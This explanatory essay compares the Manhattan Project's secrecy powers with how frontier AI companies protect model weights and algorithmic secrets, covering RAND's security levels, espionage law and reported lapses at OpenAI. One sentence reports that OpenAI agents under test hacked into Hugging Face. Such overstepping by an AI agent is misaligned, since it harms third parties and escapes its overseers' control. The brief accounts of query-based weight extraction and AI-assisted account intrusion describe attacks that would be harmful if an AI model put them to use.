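# Wartime secrecy powers that private frontier AI companies lack

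## What wartime secrecy protected and what an AI company must protect

Wartime secrecy powers let a government at war silence people who never agreed to keep a secret, and punish those who talk with more than the loss of a job. The United States used many of them in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. The Army ran the project, officials could classify its papers, anyone who leaked them could be prosecuted under the Espionage Act, and its younger men could be drafted. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, and some people in and around the industry argue that what these frontier AI companies know deserves similar protection. The companies have no such powers. They also employ foreign nationals, sell to the public, and grew out of a research field that until recently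 published nearly everything.

### The Manhattan Project in outline

Secrecy in American nuclear physics began as a request in 1939, when refugee physicists in the United States asked their colleagues to stop publishing papers on uranium fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus that releases a bomb's energy. The colleagues at first declined. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, the outbreak of war changed many minds, and a committee that the National Research Council formed in April 1940 got most scientists to hold such papers back. In June 1940 the uranium work came under a new federal body, the National Defense Research Committee, which matched its security rules to those of the Army and Navy. The rules already required the classification of sensitive material, a clearance for every employee, and compartmentalisation,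 which means giving each person only the information needed for their task.

The programme's leaders turned it over to the Army in 1942 because they needed someone to build factories and thought the Army was best able to enforce secrecy in wartime. Colonel James Marshall took charge in June, and on 13 August the Army formally created the Manhattan Engineer District, which gave the project its name. On 17 September the Army put Leslie Groves, the engineer officer who had built the Pentagon, in charge of the whole project. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, records that Groves moved within two days to acquire the main production site in Tennessee and that President Roosevelt approved full-scale construction on 28 December. The project eventually cost more than $2 billion. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium, reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium, and a laboratory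 at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs.

Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, estimates that roughly half a million people had worked on the bomb by August 1945, about one American in 250 and far more than the usual figure suggests. Los Alamos accounted for a couple of thousand of them at most. The project's once-secret personnel report lists 125,310 active employees at the peak in June 1944, but about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. Hires far exceeded peak employment because of turnover, with construction work at Hanford replacing about a fifth of its workers in an average month.

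Nearly all of these people knew only a fragment of the project. Most workers did not know what their plant made, and officials gave those at one uranium plant a plausible but false explanation of the process. Groves applied the same rule to Congress and the rest of the executive branch. In 1944 the War Department briefed seven congressional leaders, and the other members approved the money without knowing what it was for. The secrecy was meant to keep Germany and Japan from learning that the Allies had any interest in atomic weapons, since the news might have hastened a German bomb or brought saboteurs. It was also meant to ensure that the first bomb fell by surprise.

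The basic rules of this regime were two years old when the Army arrived, and the means of policing them took longer to build than the few months often claimed. The District got its own intelligence section in February 1943. The Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters to keep quiet about atomic energy on 28 June 1943, and the District took over all of the project's counterintelligence work only around the start of 1944, some eighteen months after Marshall's appointment. Even then, information kept leaking in small ways. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* reports that the official history counts over 1,500 cases in which project information reached people who should not have had it, most of them apparently careless. Investigators found no German or Japanese spies, and they learned of the Soviet spies at Los Alamos only after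 the war.

### Weights and algorithmic secrets

An AI company has less to hide than the Army had, but part of what it must hide is much easier to steal. OpenAI has to protect its model weights and algorithmic secrets from theft, but it doesn't need to conceal that it exists or roughly what it makes.

Model weights are the numbers that a training run produces and that make up a finished model. They are stored in one or more files, which can total terabytes, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system that could do nearly all the mental work people do.) Anyone who copies the files has the model and needs only enough computing hardware to run it. No Manhattan Project secret worked that way. Soviet agents obtained a substantial part of the bomb's design, but the Soviet Union still had to build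 its own plants to make the explosive material. It tested its first bomb in 1949, and the work took about 600,000 people, according to estimates that Wellerstein has seen.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training or running models, such as a change to the training procedure that gets the same result with far less computing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, from the American policy research organisation RAND, points out that this knowledge is spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and employees' memories, and that some of it can be passed on in a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. In 2023, as AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) recounts, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models, without having to take a model file.

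The two assets need different protection mainly because different numbers of people have to handle them. Few people need to read the weights. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on securing them, told AI Frontiers that most work in the laboratories does not require direct access to the weights of the full frontier model. A company can therefore keep them in a few data centres, let software use them without letting staff copy them, and monitor outgoing traffic. Customer access is the weak point, because the weights have to sit on machines that answer questions from the internet. Nevo said there is no reliable way yet to connect them to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract them. Researchers have already recovered parts of an OpenAI model by sending it queries. The article also counts distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Distillation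 is a loss to the company, though it copies the model's behaviour and not its weights.

Researchers remember algorithmic secrets and can take them to a rival, so a company can't protect them just by securing files. Protection depends mainly on whom the company hires, who hears what, and what happens to those who talk. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that thousands of people across the leading laboratories had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers. He thought better protection was possible, because perhaps a few dozen people at a company need the working details of any one breakthrough, and quantitative trading firms keep their secrets even though an employee could give away their advantage in an hour's talk. He also argued that the methods need strong protection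 years before the weights do, because the methods found now will go into every later model.

### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of how well a company protects its weights uses a scale from Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, who published *Securing AI Model Weights* for RAND in 2024. They identified 38 ways of attacking weights, estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker that a defence ought to stop. SL1 is enough against amateur hackers and untargeted attacks. SL3 is meant for criminal syndicates and for insiders, people with authorised access who could leak, steal or sabotage. SL5 is meant for a top-priority operation by the most capable state agencies, which might assign more than 1,000 people for years to recruit the company's staff, tamper with hardware and hack the network at the same time. *SL5 Standard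 for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to turn SL5 into concrete requirements, defines it only as security that "could plausibly thwart" such an operation. RAND's later study of algorithmic insights has a parallel five-level scale and lists 44 ways of attacking those insights.

Google described its own security as in line with SL2 in the model card that documents Gemini 2.5 and its testing, according to AI Frontiers in August 2025. According to the same article, nobody can say exactly which level each frontier company has reached. SL2 is one step above protection from hobbyists, and it does not cover an employee determined to steal, the threat that most worried the Army.

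### The case for the comparison, and the plainest objection

Aschenbrenner makes the best-known argument for treating AI companies like wartime laboratories. He expects AI to become decisive in military competition, and expects China and other states to make stealing it their top intelligence priority once they believe the same. He estimates that the algorithmic secrets are worth a tenfold to hundredfold advantage in computing. He says companies protect their technology about as well as an ordinary start-up protects its software, and could not protect it well enough alone even if they tried. The last claim is the one that matters for secrecy powers, but it has little support. It rests largely on an unnamed security expert, who thought that China could probably still steal the weights after an all-out private effort and that only something close to a government project would reduce the odds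 to below 10 percent.

Aschenbrenner also cites the case of Leo Szilard, a refugee physicist who in 1940 pressed Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite might serve in a reactor. Fermi agreed, with some anger. In early 1941 a German physicist measured graphite wrongly and had no published figure to check against. The German project turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner considers the mistake that doomed it. He may overstate the importance of this error, since Gosling emphasizes the German government's failure to settle on a coherent strategy. But the episode does show how much withholding a single result can matter. It is an awkward example for anyone who wants the Army's powers, though, because Szilard persuaded Fermi and no one compelled him.

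The AI Frontiers article of April 2025 treats the comparison as a practical question of what buildings, staff and security a project on the wartime scale would need. It exaggerates the isolation of Los Alamos by saying that people there were cut off from all communication with the outside world. They could still send and receive mail, which the Army censored.

The most obvious objection is that a weapons project with one customer is unlike an industry. The government paid for the bomb, set the deadline and took everything the project made. It could hide the whole project because it had no one to sell to. An AI company depends on letting the public use its product, and it competes for staff with firms that ask less of them. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers sent to live in rural North Dakota would leave for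 a start-up. Aschenbrenner's reply is that a measure that slows one company by a tenth hurts it against its rivals, while the same measure applied to every company does the country little harm compared with losing its lead to theft. That answers the worry about competition if someone can bind all the companies at once, which no company can do, but it doesn't address the need to serve customers. The objection is weaker for unreleased models. For months before release, and sometimes longer, only a company's own staff use its strongest model, which makes the company somewhat more like a wartime laboratory.

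### Powers and practices

Much of what people admire in Manhattan Project security needed no special authority. The Nuclear Museum notes that every worker at its sites wore a badge showing a photograph, a job and a level of clearance, and any company can issue badges. Any company can also compartmentalise its work if it accepts slower progress. These are secrecy practices, which an organisation can adopt by its own decision. A secrecy power is the legal or physical ability to bind people who have not agreed to be bound, or to punish them beyond dismissal and damages. In 1943, counterintelligence agents identified employees passing information out of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley. The laboratory dismissed them, as any employer could. The Army then used a secrecy power by drafting those it could and posting them to harmless jobs where it could watch them.

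A confidentiality agreement is a practice rather than a power, since the employee signs it and the usual remedy is a lawsuit. Some of what Aschenbrenner says only a government can supply is harder to classify. The threat of prison is a power, but the National Security Agency's knowledge of how foreign services attack is expertise, which the government could share without compelling anyone. Vetting is part practice and part power, because a company can check the past of an applicant who consents but cannot open the government's files on that person.

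Secrecy powers also differ in whom they bind, what penalty backs them, how fast they take effect and whether they reach outsiders. Army regulations placed the duty to protect classified information on soldiers, on the War Department's civilians, and on the managers and staff of every firm doing classified work. A company's rules bind only those who sign its contracts. Penalties matter most when the temptation is large. Aschenbrenner imagines a Chinese laboratory offering $100 million to someone who knows the secrets, and the threat of dismissal would do little to deter someone from accepting that much money. Speed matters too, because an algorithmic secret may spread or become outdated in the months or even years that a government background check can take.

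Wartime secrecy measures could cover people without threatening them with penalties. The censorship request of June 1943 was voluntary and went to every editor and broadcaster in the country, including those who had never signed anything with the Manhattan Project. It still worked fairly well. Late that year a *Washington Post* columnist mentioned a huge secret War Department project in Washington State, and the wire services picked the story up, but the Office of Censorship had it withdrawn before it spread far. An AI company that finds its training method in a newspaper can also ask for the story to be withdrawn, but the editor would not have a war effort to consider when deciding whether to comply.

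## Military command over the whole project

Leslie Groves could impose one secrecy rule on a university laboratory, a chemical manufacturer and an Army post because all of them answered to him. Any employer can compartmentalise its own work, but Groves could do so across thousands of contractors that would never have agreed on the rules among themselves. He met most of the limits of his authority in 1943, when he needed scientists who were free to refuse him.

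### What Groves controlled

The authority came from President Roosevelt. In March 1942 he wrote to Vannevar Bush, head of the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the government's wartime research agency, and made "absolute secrecy" a condition of the bomb work. Wellerstein explains in *Documents from Restricted Data* that officials came to read the phrase as a mandate to hide even the fact that a secret project existed. A Military Policy Committee of Bush, a general and an admiral oversaw Groves, and James Conant, the president of Harvard, sat in as Bush's deputy. In June 1943 Roosevelt addressed Groves as the man in charge of all the development and manufacturing (*Roosevelt's letter to Groves*, 1943).

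The people above Groves supervised him lightly. In an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, he recalled going eight or nine months without reporting to General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, and said that in Marshall's place he would have demanded reports. According to the museum, he also recalled that Bush, who had a whole agency to run, paid little attention to anything that was going smoothly.

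Money was the weak point in the Army's control of the project, because Groves had no command over Congress and he and Stimson, the Secretary of War, had to persuade it. At first the project drew on the general appropriation for Army engineers, so Groves didn't have to ask Congress for money specifically for it. Wellerstein writes that the project's leaders feared Congress because it could cut off the funds or force a public debate, whereas German knowledge of the project probably couldn't have stopped it. In February 1945, even though the War Department had already briefed the congressional leaders, Representative Albert Engel of Michigan threatened to attack the budget and air the rumours he had heard unless someone told him the secret. Stimson refused. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, Stimson and another member of the House Appropriations Committee then talked Engel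 out of objecting on the floor by promising him a visit to some of the sites. In May he and four colleagues toured the Tennessee plants for two days, and they left ready to support the next budget.

Groves took longer to gain control of counterintelligence. At first the Army's intelligence staff in Washington handled this work, and John Lansdale, a lawyer in civilian life, ran a small group there for the project under a cover name. Lansdale asked each regional Army command to pick an officer who would report directly to him, bypassing the officer's own commanding general. The group worked in the Pentagon but in practice answered to Groves. Late in 1943 the War Department decided to hand domestic counterintelligence to the regional commands, along with the files on individuals that the project's security officers relied on. Lansdale asked for an exemption but did not get one. In December Groves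 moved the whole group into the Manhattan District and made Lansdale his special assistant.

By the end the District had eleven branch intelligence offices, from New York to Pasadena. Its agents took undercover jobs in project laboratories and plants, and posed as hotel clerks, painters or gamblers when following suspects. They also had access to FBI information. A general who wanted to know whether a contractor's employee was talking to a foreign consulate could order his own people to find out.

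### How an order reached a laboratory

An exchange about heavy water in October 1943 shows how Groves's instructions reached a university laboratory. Arthur Compton, the civilian physicist who directed the project's laboratory at the University of Chicago, had set out a research programme on 22 September, and Major Peterson, the Army officer responsible for the Chicago work, had approved it. Groves sent his comments to District headquarters on 5 October. Headquarters replied six days later, in the Manhattan District's *Program of the work Related to Use of P-9* (1943), that it had passed his points to Peterson and Compton with instructions to modify the programme. The matter was technical, but Groves could have sent a secrecy rule the same way.

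To enforce compartmentalisation, the District's regulations required managers to divide employees into small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work. Scientists had worked under similar rules before the Army arrived, but the Army extended them to almost everything the project did, including purchasing. Engineers split up the blueprints for the production plants so that no one person could work out much from the sheets they had. Equipment orders barred firms from making and assembling an item in the same place. Plant managers spread raw material orders over several suppliers so that nobody could guess the purpose from the quantities.

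Senior leaders followed the secrecy rules too. In an interview published by Manhattan Project Voices, Conant recalled that towards the end of the project he shared an office with an engineer, his deputy chairman at another research body, who did not know that Conant had anything to do with the bomb.

Laboratories that needed to exchange results did so under written agreements. In June 1943 Groves met Compton and Oppenheimer to settle what the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories could share. They agreed to exchange only data that would help the work at both places, and they ruled out information about production reactors, weapons and schedules. They named the people who could take part and the permitted forms of exchange, such as formal reports and secret letters. The most sensitive matters could be discussed only when Oppenheimer or a designated group leader visited Chicago. Anyone who needed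 information outside an agreement had to apply to the district engineer or Groves.

District inspectors then checked that contractors complied. They reviewed a firm's document storage, recruitment, letters and the statements it filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission when it issued stock. When a contract ended, they made sure the firm had returned its classified papers or could protect them. A private company can write similar clauses into its own contracts, but its suppliers can refuse them.

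Many scientists thought the rules slowed the work. Leo Szilard told a congressional committee after the war that compartmentalisation had kept people from realising that enough uranium-235 for a bomb could be made, and that without the policy the country could have had the weapon eighteen months earlier. No one can check that figure, and Szilard was among the policy's fiercest critics. He also complained that important information leaked across the barriers anyway; if so, they must have done less harm. More moderate people had similar worries. Compton suggested in December 1942 that more people should be free of the restrictions, and Richard Tolman, Groves's own scientific adviser, thought the June 1943 rules might prove too strict. British officials found that the Americans also used the policy as an excuse for withholding information from them. Groves always maintained that it made people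 more efficient by keeping them at their own jobs. James Franck, a physicist on the project, may have given the fairest verdict in September 1945, when he said that the Army had to be unrelenting and that this had wasted a great deal of talent and time.

### Where command gave way

Groves first planned to run Los Alamos as a military laboratory, with its scientists commissioned as officers. Oppenheimer was willing, but Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, physicists he was trying to recruit from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, refused. Gosling records that neither thought a military environment suited research. Their refusal mattered because the laboratory had no staff yet. In a letter of 25 February 1943 that Oppenheimer could show to recruits, Groves and Conant (1943), in *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer*, promised that the laboratory would stay civilian until at least January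 1944. After that, they wrote, the dangers of the work and the need for security would require commissioned officers, though no civilian would have to accept a commission. The Army never made that change.

The same letter made Oppenheimer responsible for secrecy among the civilian staff and their families. The commanding officer of the post, who reported directly to Groves, supplied guards to enforce the precautions that Oppenheimer, as scientific director, thought necessary. Groves therefore had full command of physical security and the soldiers, but had to work through Oppenheimer with the scientists. His tone reflected this in *Oppenheimer's Travel Guidance* (Groves, 1943), where he "requested" in July 1943 that Oppenheimer stop flying, avoid driving more than a few miles and take a guard when he drove around town.

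Edward Condon, whom Oppenheimer had chosen as his deputy, resigned on 26 April 1943 after about a month in the job. He had run research at the electrical company Westinghouse and thought that compartmentalisation would cut Los Alamos off from the laboratories it depended on. He told Oppenheimer that the policy meant attempting a very hard job "with three hands tied behind your back," and went back to Westinghouse. Seidel writes in *Here's your damned organization chart* that Oppenheimer never managed to replace him and relied on scientists with little administrative experience. The resignation did not change Groves's rule, and the project lost one of the few people who knew how to run a large laboratory.

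Oppenheimer got further by staying. He had wanted open discussion from the start. In March 1943 he invited the physicist Enrico Fermi to a three-week conference, because information had been so compartmentalised that everyone would benefit from long discussions. In May, at the physicist Hans Bethe's suggestion, the laboratory began a weekly colloquium for its scientists. Groves called it a major hazard. Oppenheimer replied that people keep secrets better when they understand why the secrets matter, and that the meetings were good for morale. Groves gave in on condition that technicians stayed away and nobody discussed production schedules or the engineering at other sites, though the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* notes that Los Alamos badly needed that information.

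Oppenheimer's written policy of June 1943 was also looser than the District's. It let people see a document if reading it would help them work better or make it easier for them to keep the secret. Group leaders could open particular items to their people, and nobody regulated conversation. The scientists were careless with documents, and night patrols confiscated about thirty unsecured ones a week. According to the Department of Energy, the laboratory's leaders took these lapses seriously because they feared that the Army would use them as a reason to take over internal security. Groves had backed down over uniforms but kept the right to change his mind, and the threat had some of the effect of an order.

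The openness at Los Alamos may also have helped the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, the two scientists who passed bomb designs from the laboratory to Soviet agents, both belonged to the group whose discussions Oppenheimer had kept open. Tighter rules might have limited what each could learn, but military command alone would not have stopped the leaks, since David Greenglass, who also passed on information from the laboratory, was an Army sergeant.

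Staff elsewhere found another way round the chain of command. The minutes of the Military Policy Committee (1943) for 13 August mention that Irving Lowen appealed to the White House on behalf of dissatisfied people at the Chicago laboratory. The committee discussed the appeal briefly.

### Oppenheimer's clearance

When a valuable person was also a security risk, Groves decided the matter himself. He made Oppenheimer director in February 1943 knowing that Oppenheimer had only an interim clearance. Oppenheimer had given money to Communist-supported causes during the 1930s, and his wife, brother and sister-in-law were former Communists. That spring Boris Pash, a counterintelligence officer with the Army's Western Defense Command, was investigating Soviet espionage at the Berkeley laboratory, and some suspects had links to Oppenheimer. Pash reported on 29 June that Oppenheimer might still be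 connected with the Communist Party.

Pash suggested replacing Oppenheimer or training a deputy who could take over. He recommended bringing Oppenheimer to Washington, warning him about the Espionage Act and letting him know how much the government knew. Pash thought Oppenheimer would cooperate to protect his own reputation. He also proposed assigning bodyguards who would monitor Oppenheimer. Groves went to Los Alamos, and on 15 July he directed that Oppenheimer be cleared. A few days later he told the security officers in writing to issue the clearance at once, "irrespective of the information which you have concerning Mr. Oppenheimer", because the project could not do without Oppenheimer.

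At the 1954 hearing that cost Oppenheimer his clearance, Groves testified that security officers had reported that they "could not and would not clear him" (*Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). He said he had read the original interviews himself because a security officer would not know the significance of much that was in them. Asked whether he would clear Oppenheimer under the Atomic Energy Act then in force, Groves said no. As he read the Act, an official had to refuse anyone who might be a danger, however useful the person was. In 1943 he had been free to weigh usefulness against risk, and he was responsible for both building the bomb and keeping it secret.

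Officials were already overriding security officers before Groves took command. In February 1942 the Navy refused to clear Compton because he had signed petitions that it considered too radical, and Bush overruled it. Bush argued that it could be safer to bring a risky scientist into the project, under a secrecy oath and observation, than to leave him outside with what he already knew. Groves had the staff for such observation, and counterintelligence agents went almost everywhere with Oppenheimer, Compton and a few other leading scientists, acting as their drivers and guards.

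### A company's chain of command

The head of an AI company can do some of what Groves did. Managers can restrict access to code and documents, divide staff into teams, and dismiss people, as OpenAI did in October 2026 with an engineer it suspected of hiding a recording device. But they can't order anyone to stay, and they answer to people who can remove them. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, and he had his job back within days. Groves faced the same kind of pressure when Bacher and Rabi balked, but it was weaker once people had moved to Los Alamos, because leaving together would have meant abandoning a war project and the younger men would have faced the draft.

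A researcher who finds an AI company's rules oppressive can join a competitor with looser ones. When Condon left Los Alamos over its security rules, he returned to a firm that was not building its own bomb. Groves's limits on what Chicago could tell Los Alamos applied to both laboratories at once, and no American rival gained from the delay.

A company also can't easily watch its own leaders. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, lost its chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 12 November 2026. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Huang had admitted to an affair with a woman whom US officials suspect of spying for China. Nvidia's board does not think that company secrets leaked, and China denies any espionage. Kathy Lavinder, who recruits corporate security staff, told Reuters that even a well-staffed team can't dictate the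 boss's private life. "Security teams don't have a veto," she said (*Help wanted*, The Straits Times). The Army's security officers had no veto over Oppenheimer either, but after overruling them, Groves could have Oppenheimer watched. A company employee who proposed surveillance of the chief executive would need a board willing to back the proposal.

### OpenAI's reported lapses

A Reuters investigation that NDTV carried in November 2026 gives the most detailed public account of how an AI company handled internal secrecy. Five people familiar with OpenAI said some staff had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. These staff took their warnings to senior leaders and the board, and some thought management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. In 2023 Aschenbrenner, who still worked at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI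 is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some board members after that year's break-in to the company's internal messages.

Much of the concern was about how much employees could see. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their job. Much of the research documentation was on the code-hosting service GitHub and the messaging service Slack. This was nearly the opposite of the District's rule that nobody should have more information than their job required. People familiar with the company suggested that the repository's size and disorder might have deterred attackers in the past, but AI agents can now search it quickly. Three people also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed its internal tools for security, even though employees often modified them.

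OpenAI disputes part of this. It said that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one holds neither all of its code nor the model weights. It also said that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. Both the company and one of the sources said that it has restricted access to sensitive work. The sources are anonymous and some of their complaints are years old, but OpenAI's reply does not contradict the main point, that a large shared repository exists and many employees can read it. In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used a model made by Anthropic to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and through those accounts they got into the repository and read it.

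In August, according to one of the sources, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure. Two people said that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who also oversees product development, is now in charge of securing internal systems. That gives one person control over both speed and secrecy, as Groves had, though Sottiaux's chief executive and board take a closer interest in his work than Marshall took in Groves's.

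### Competition and speed

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that competition is so tense that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to protect against the country's greatest adversaries. Reuters adds that extra security can delay research and might complicate the companies' plans to go public.

The companies' recent hiring doesn't fit so strong a claim. According to figures Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs, which tracks hiring, Anthropic hired 9 people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November. OpenAI hired 9 in 2025 and 22 in 2026, and Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Most of the salaries are between $200,000 and $500,000. The numbers are small and count hires rather than current staff, so they are weak evidence of how well the companies are staffed. They also depend on how Revelio defines counterintelligence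 work. Still, hiring at Anthropic and OpenAI has clearly increased, and Revelio says such hiring is new at frontier AI companies.

The Army found security staff more easily than AI companies do. In 1944 the District's security division drew 25 officers and 137 enlisted men from the War Department's counterintelligence pool. AI companies have to outbid one another for former intelligence officers. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who now runs a security firm, told Reuters that there are not enough experienced people to meet the demand.

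The companies have also changed how their offices work. The Financial Times reported in November, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, that OpenAI closes off parts of its offices with tented spaces and turnstiles, and that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. The District used the same methods on a larger scale, and they take time from people who could be building models. If the single source is right about the size of OpenAI's transfer of engineers, the transfer probably slowed the company more than any of the new hires did.

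Groves recalled that every security decision, including whom to clear, gave way to finishing the bomb: "Speed of accomplishment was paramount." He was racing Germany, and he employed people his officers distrusted because he could not spare them. Government projects, then, can also put speed ahead of security. Companies have the added worry that if they move engineers to security, a rival will keep its own on products. That worry shrinks when all of them feel threatened at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all tightened their controls without anyone having to order them to act together. Competition also gives each company a reason to guard what it knows, since a stolen method is worth most to a competitor.

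The timing suggests that embarrassment was a major reason OpenAI acted on security. Hacktron's break-in came in July, when OpenAI agents under test also hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, and prompted questions from the White House. The reported transfer of engineers followed in August. OpenAI announced its "next internal security sprint" only after Reuters had asked it to comment on the staff warnings, some of which were about four years old. DePue's claim fits those four years better than the autumn of 2026.

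The hiring figures can't show whether the new measures are enough. In late October 2026, when most of Anthropic's 33 hires were presumably already at work, a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of its models. Anthropic said the data included some business contact information for customers and partners and a set of basic user account records.

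## Criminal punishment for disclosure

Groves could dismiss a civilian who talked, but imprisoning one required the Justice Department to bring charges and a court to convict. The threat of prosecution rested on the Espionage Act of 1917, which protected the Manhattan Project's secrets because they concerned the nation's defence. An AI company relies mainly on the contracts its staff sign and on the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which protects a secret because it is worth money to its owner.

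### The Espionage Act

The Act's main provisions are now sections 793 and 794 of the federal criminal code. Section 794 covers passing information relating to the national defence to a foreign government or one of its agents or citizens. The prosecutor must prove that the defendant intended the information to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or had reason to believe that it would. The maximum sentence is life in prison, except in a few cases where a court can impose death, such as when the information directly concerned nuclear weapons or war plans.

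Section 793 carries up to ten years in prison and covers more kinds of conduct. It punishes people who collect or copy defence information with the same intent or reason to believe. It also punishes anyone who has such information and wilfully passes it to a person "not entitled to receive it", and anyone entrusted with it who loses it through gross negligence. Someone can therefore commit a crime by giving a defence document to another American, with no wish to harm the country. If the person passes on the information by word of mouth, the prosecutor must also prove that they had reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

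Neither section mentions classification. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court explained how far the Act extends. Mihail Gorin, who worked in Los Angeles for the Soviet travel agency Intourist, had paid a civilian investigator in naval intelligence for reports, mostly about Japanese activities in the United States. His lawyers argued that the Act covered only the military places and things it listed. The Court read "national defense" more broadly, to include the armed forces and "the related activities of national preparedness", and let the jury decide whether a particular report qualified. It held that the Act was not too vague because the intent requirement confined it to people acting in bad faith. It also held that the government didn't have to show harm to the United States if a foreign nation stood to gain.

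*United States v. Heine* (1945) limited what could be punished as espionage. Edmund Heine, who had worked for American carmakers in Europe, sent reports on the American aircraft industry to Germany before the two countries were at war. He compiled them from magazines, trade catalogues, exhibitions and conversations with people in the industry. An appeals court overturned his espionage conviction. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that people could lawfully pass on information that the armed services had published or had never tried to withhold. Later courts took from *Heine* the rule that the information must be closely held. In *United States v. Rosen* (2006), a prosecution of two pro-Israel lobbyists, the trial judge required proof that the government itself held the information closely and that disclosure could damage the United States.

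### Warnings instead of trials

The Manhattan Project used the Act mainly as a warning. Employees signed secrecy statements that cited it, and classified papers carried a stamp that forbade revealing their contents "in any manner" to an unauthorised person. In 1943 the penalty for passing a defence document to someone not entitled to it was up to ten years in prison, and the penalty for giving information to a foreign government in wartime was death or up to thirty years in prison. The signed statements could also have helped in court, because most workers knew so little that a prosecutor might have struggled to prove that someone who described a pipe or a valve understood its importance.

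The stamp slightly overstated the law. Until 1950, the Act's clause on disclosing defence information to people not entitled to receive it covered documents, photographs and objects but not speech. A worker who told a neighbour about the plant, with no foreign government involved, broke the project's rules but probably not the Act. Most of the project's leaks were careless, and few could have led to a conviction.

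Prosecutors also had to show a jury that the information concerned the national defence, which meant explaining it. This was a problem in 1942, after the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the Navy had known the Japanese plan before the Battle of Midway. Readers could infer from the story that the Americans had broken a Japanese code. The Justice Department took the case to a grand jury, but the Navy wouldn't let its officers explain why the story was so damaging, and the jurors declined to indict. The Army had the same reason for caution over the Berkeley suspects, because a public trial would have revealed that Berkeley had something worth stealing. A court would probably also have excluded the evidence that came from hidden microphones. Dismissing the suspects and drafting some of them avoided a trial.

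The government brought its main atomic espionage cases only after the bomb was public knowledge, and the need for secrecy complicated even those. When David Greenglass described the bomb's design at the Rosenberg trial in 1951, the judge cleared the spectators from the courtroom. Theodore Hall never faced charges, because the evidence against him came from decrypted Soviet cables that the government wanted to keep secret. Since 1980 a statute has made such trials easier by letting judges approve summaries in place of classified evidence. The Justice Department still dropped the *Rosen* case in 2009, partly because a trial was likely to reveal classified information.

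### What protects a company

The Economic Espionage Act makes stealing a trade secret a federal crime. A trade secret must have economic value because competitors don't generally know it and can't readily work it out by proper means, and its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. An unpublished training method can easily meet this test, and so can model weights if the company has guarded them.

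Section 1831 of the Economic Espionage Act covers theft of trade secrets by someone who intends or knows that it will benefit a foreign government or a body or agent that the government controls. An individual faces up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million. Prosecutors must prove intent or knowledge about the foreign benefit, whereas under the Espionage Act reason to believe is enough. Section 1832 requires no foreign connection, but prosecutors must show that the thief meant the secret to economically benefit someone other than the owner, and intended or knew that the owner would be harmed. The maximum prison sentence under section 1832 is ten years.

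A company can report a theft to the FBI and hand over its evidence, but only federal prosecutors can bring these charges, and section 1831 requires approval from a senior Justice Department official. Groves also depended on the Justice Department for cases against civilians, though he belonged to the same government and the Army could court-martial its own soldiers. The victim can't stop a prosecution or guarantee its result. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who took files about self-driving cars from Google before joining Uber, pleaded guilty to one count under section 1832 in 2020 and was sentenced to 18 months in prison. President Trump pardoned him the following January.

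Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has allowed owners of trade secrets to sue for damages and court orders themselves in federal court, and they need much less proof than a prosecutor does. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, accusing it of obtaining confidential hardware information through people it hired from Apple. *Apple alleges OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets, flags hardware chief's role* (Mekelburg) reports that Apple has since listed at least 481 secrets and alleges that OpenAI's hardware chief copied tens of thousands of files to a personal computer. OpenAI denies the allegations and has countersued, accusing Apple of stealing OpenAI's secrets. It has also agreed not to use the disputed material while the case continues, which may help Apple more than a prison sentence for any one engineer would. A foreign government's laboratory would be unlikely to make such an agreement.

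Confidentiality agreements support both kinds of case by showing that the company took reasonable measures and that the employee knew the information was secret, much as the signed warnings did in 1943. On their own, they let the company sue for breach of contract.

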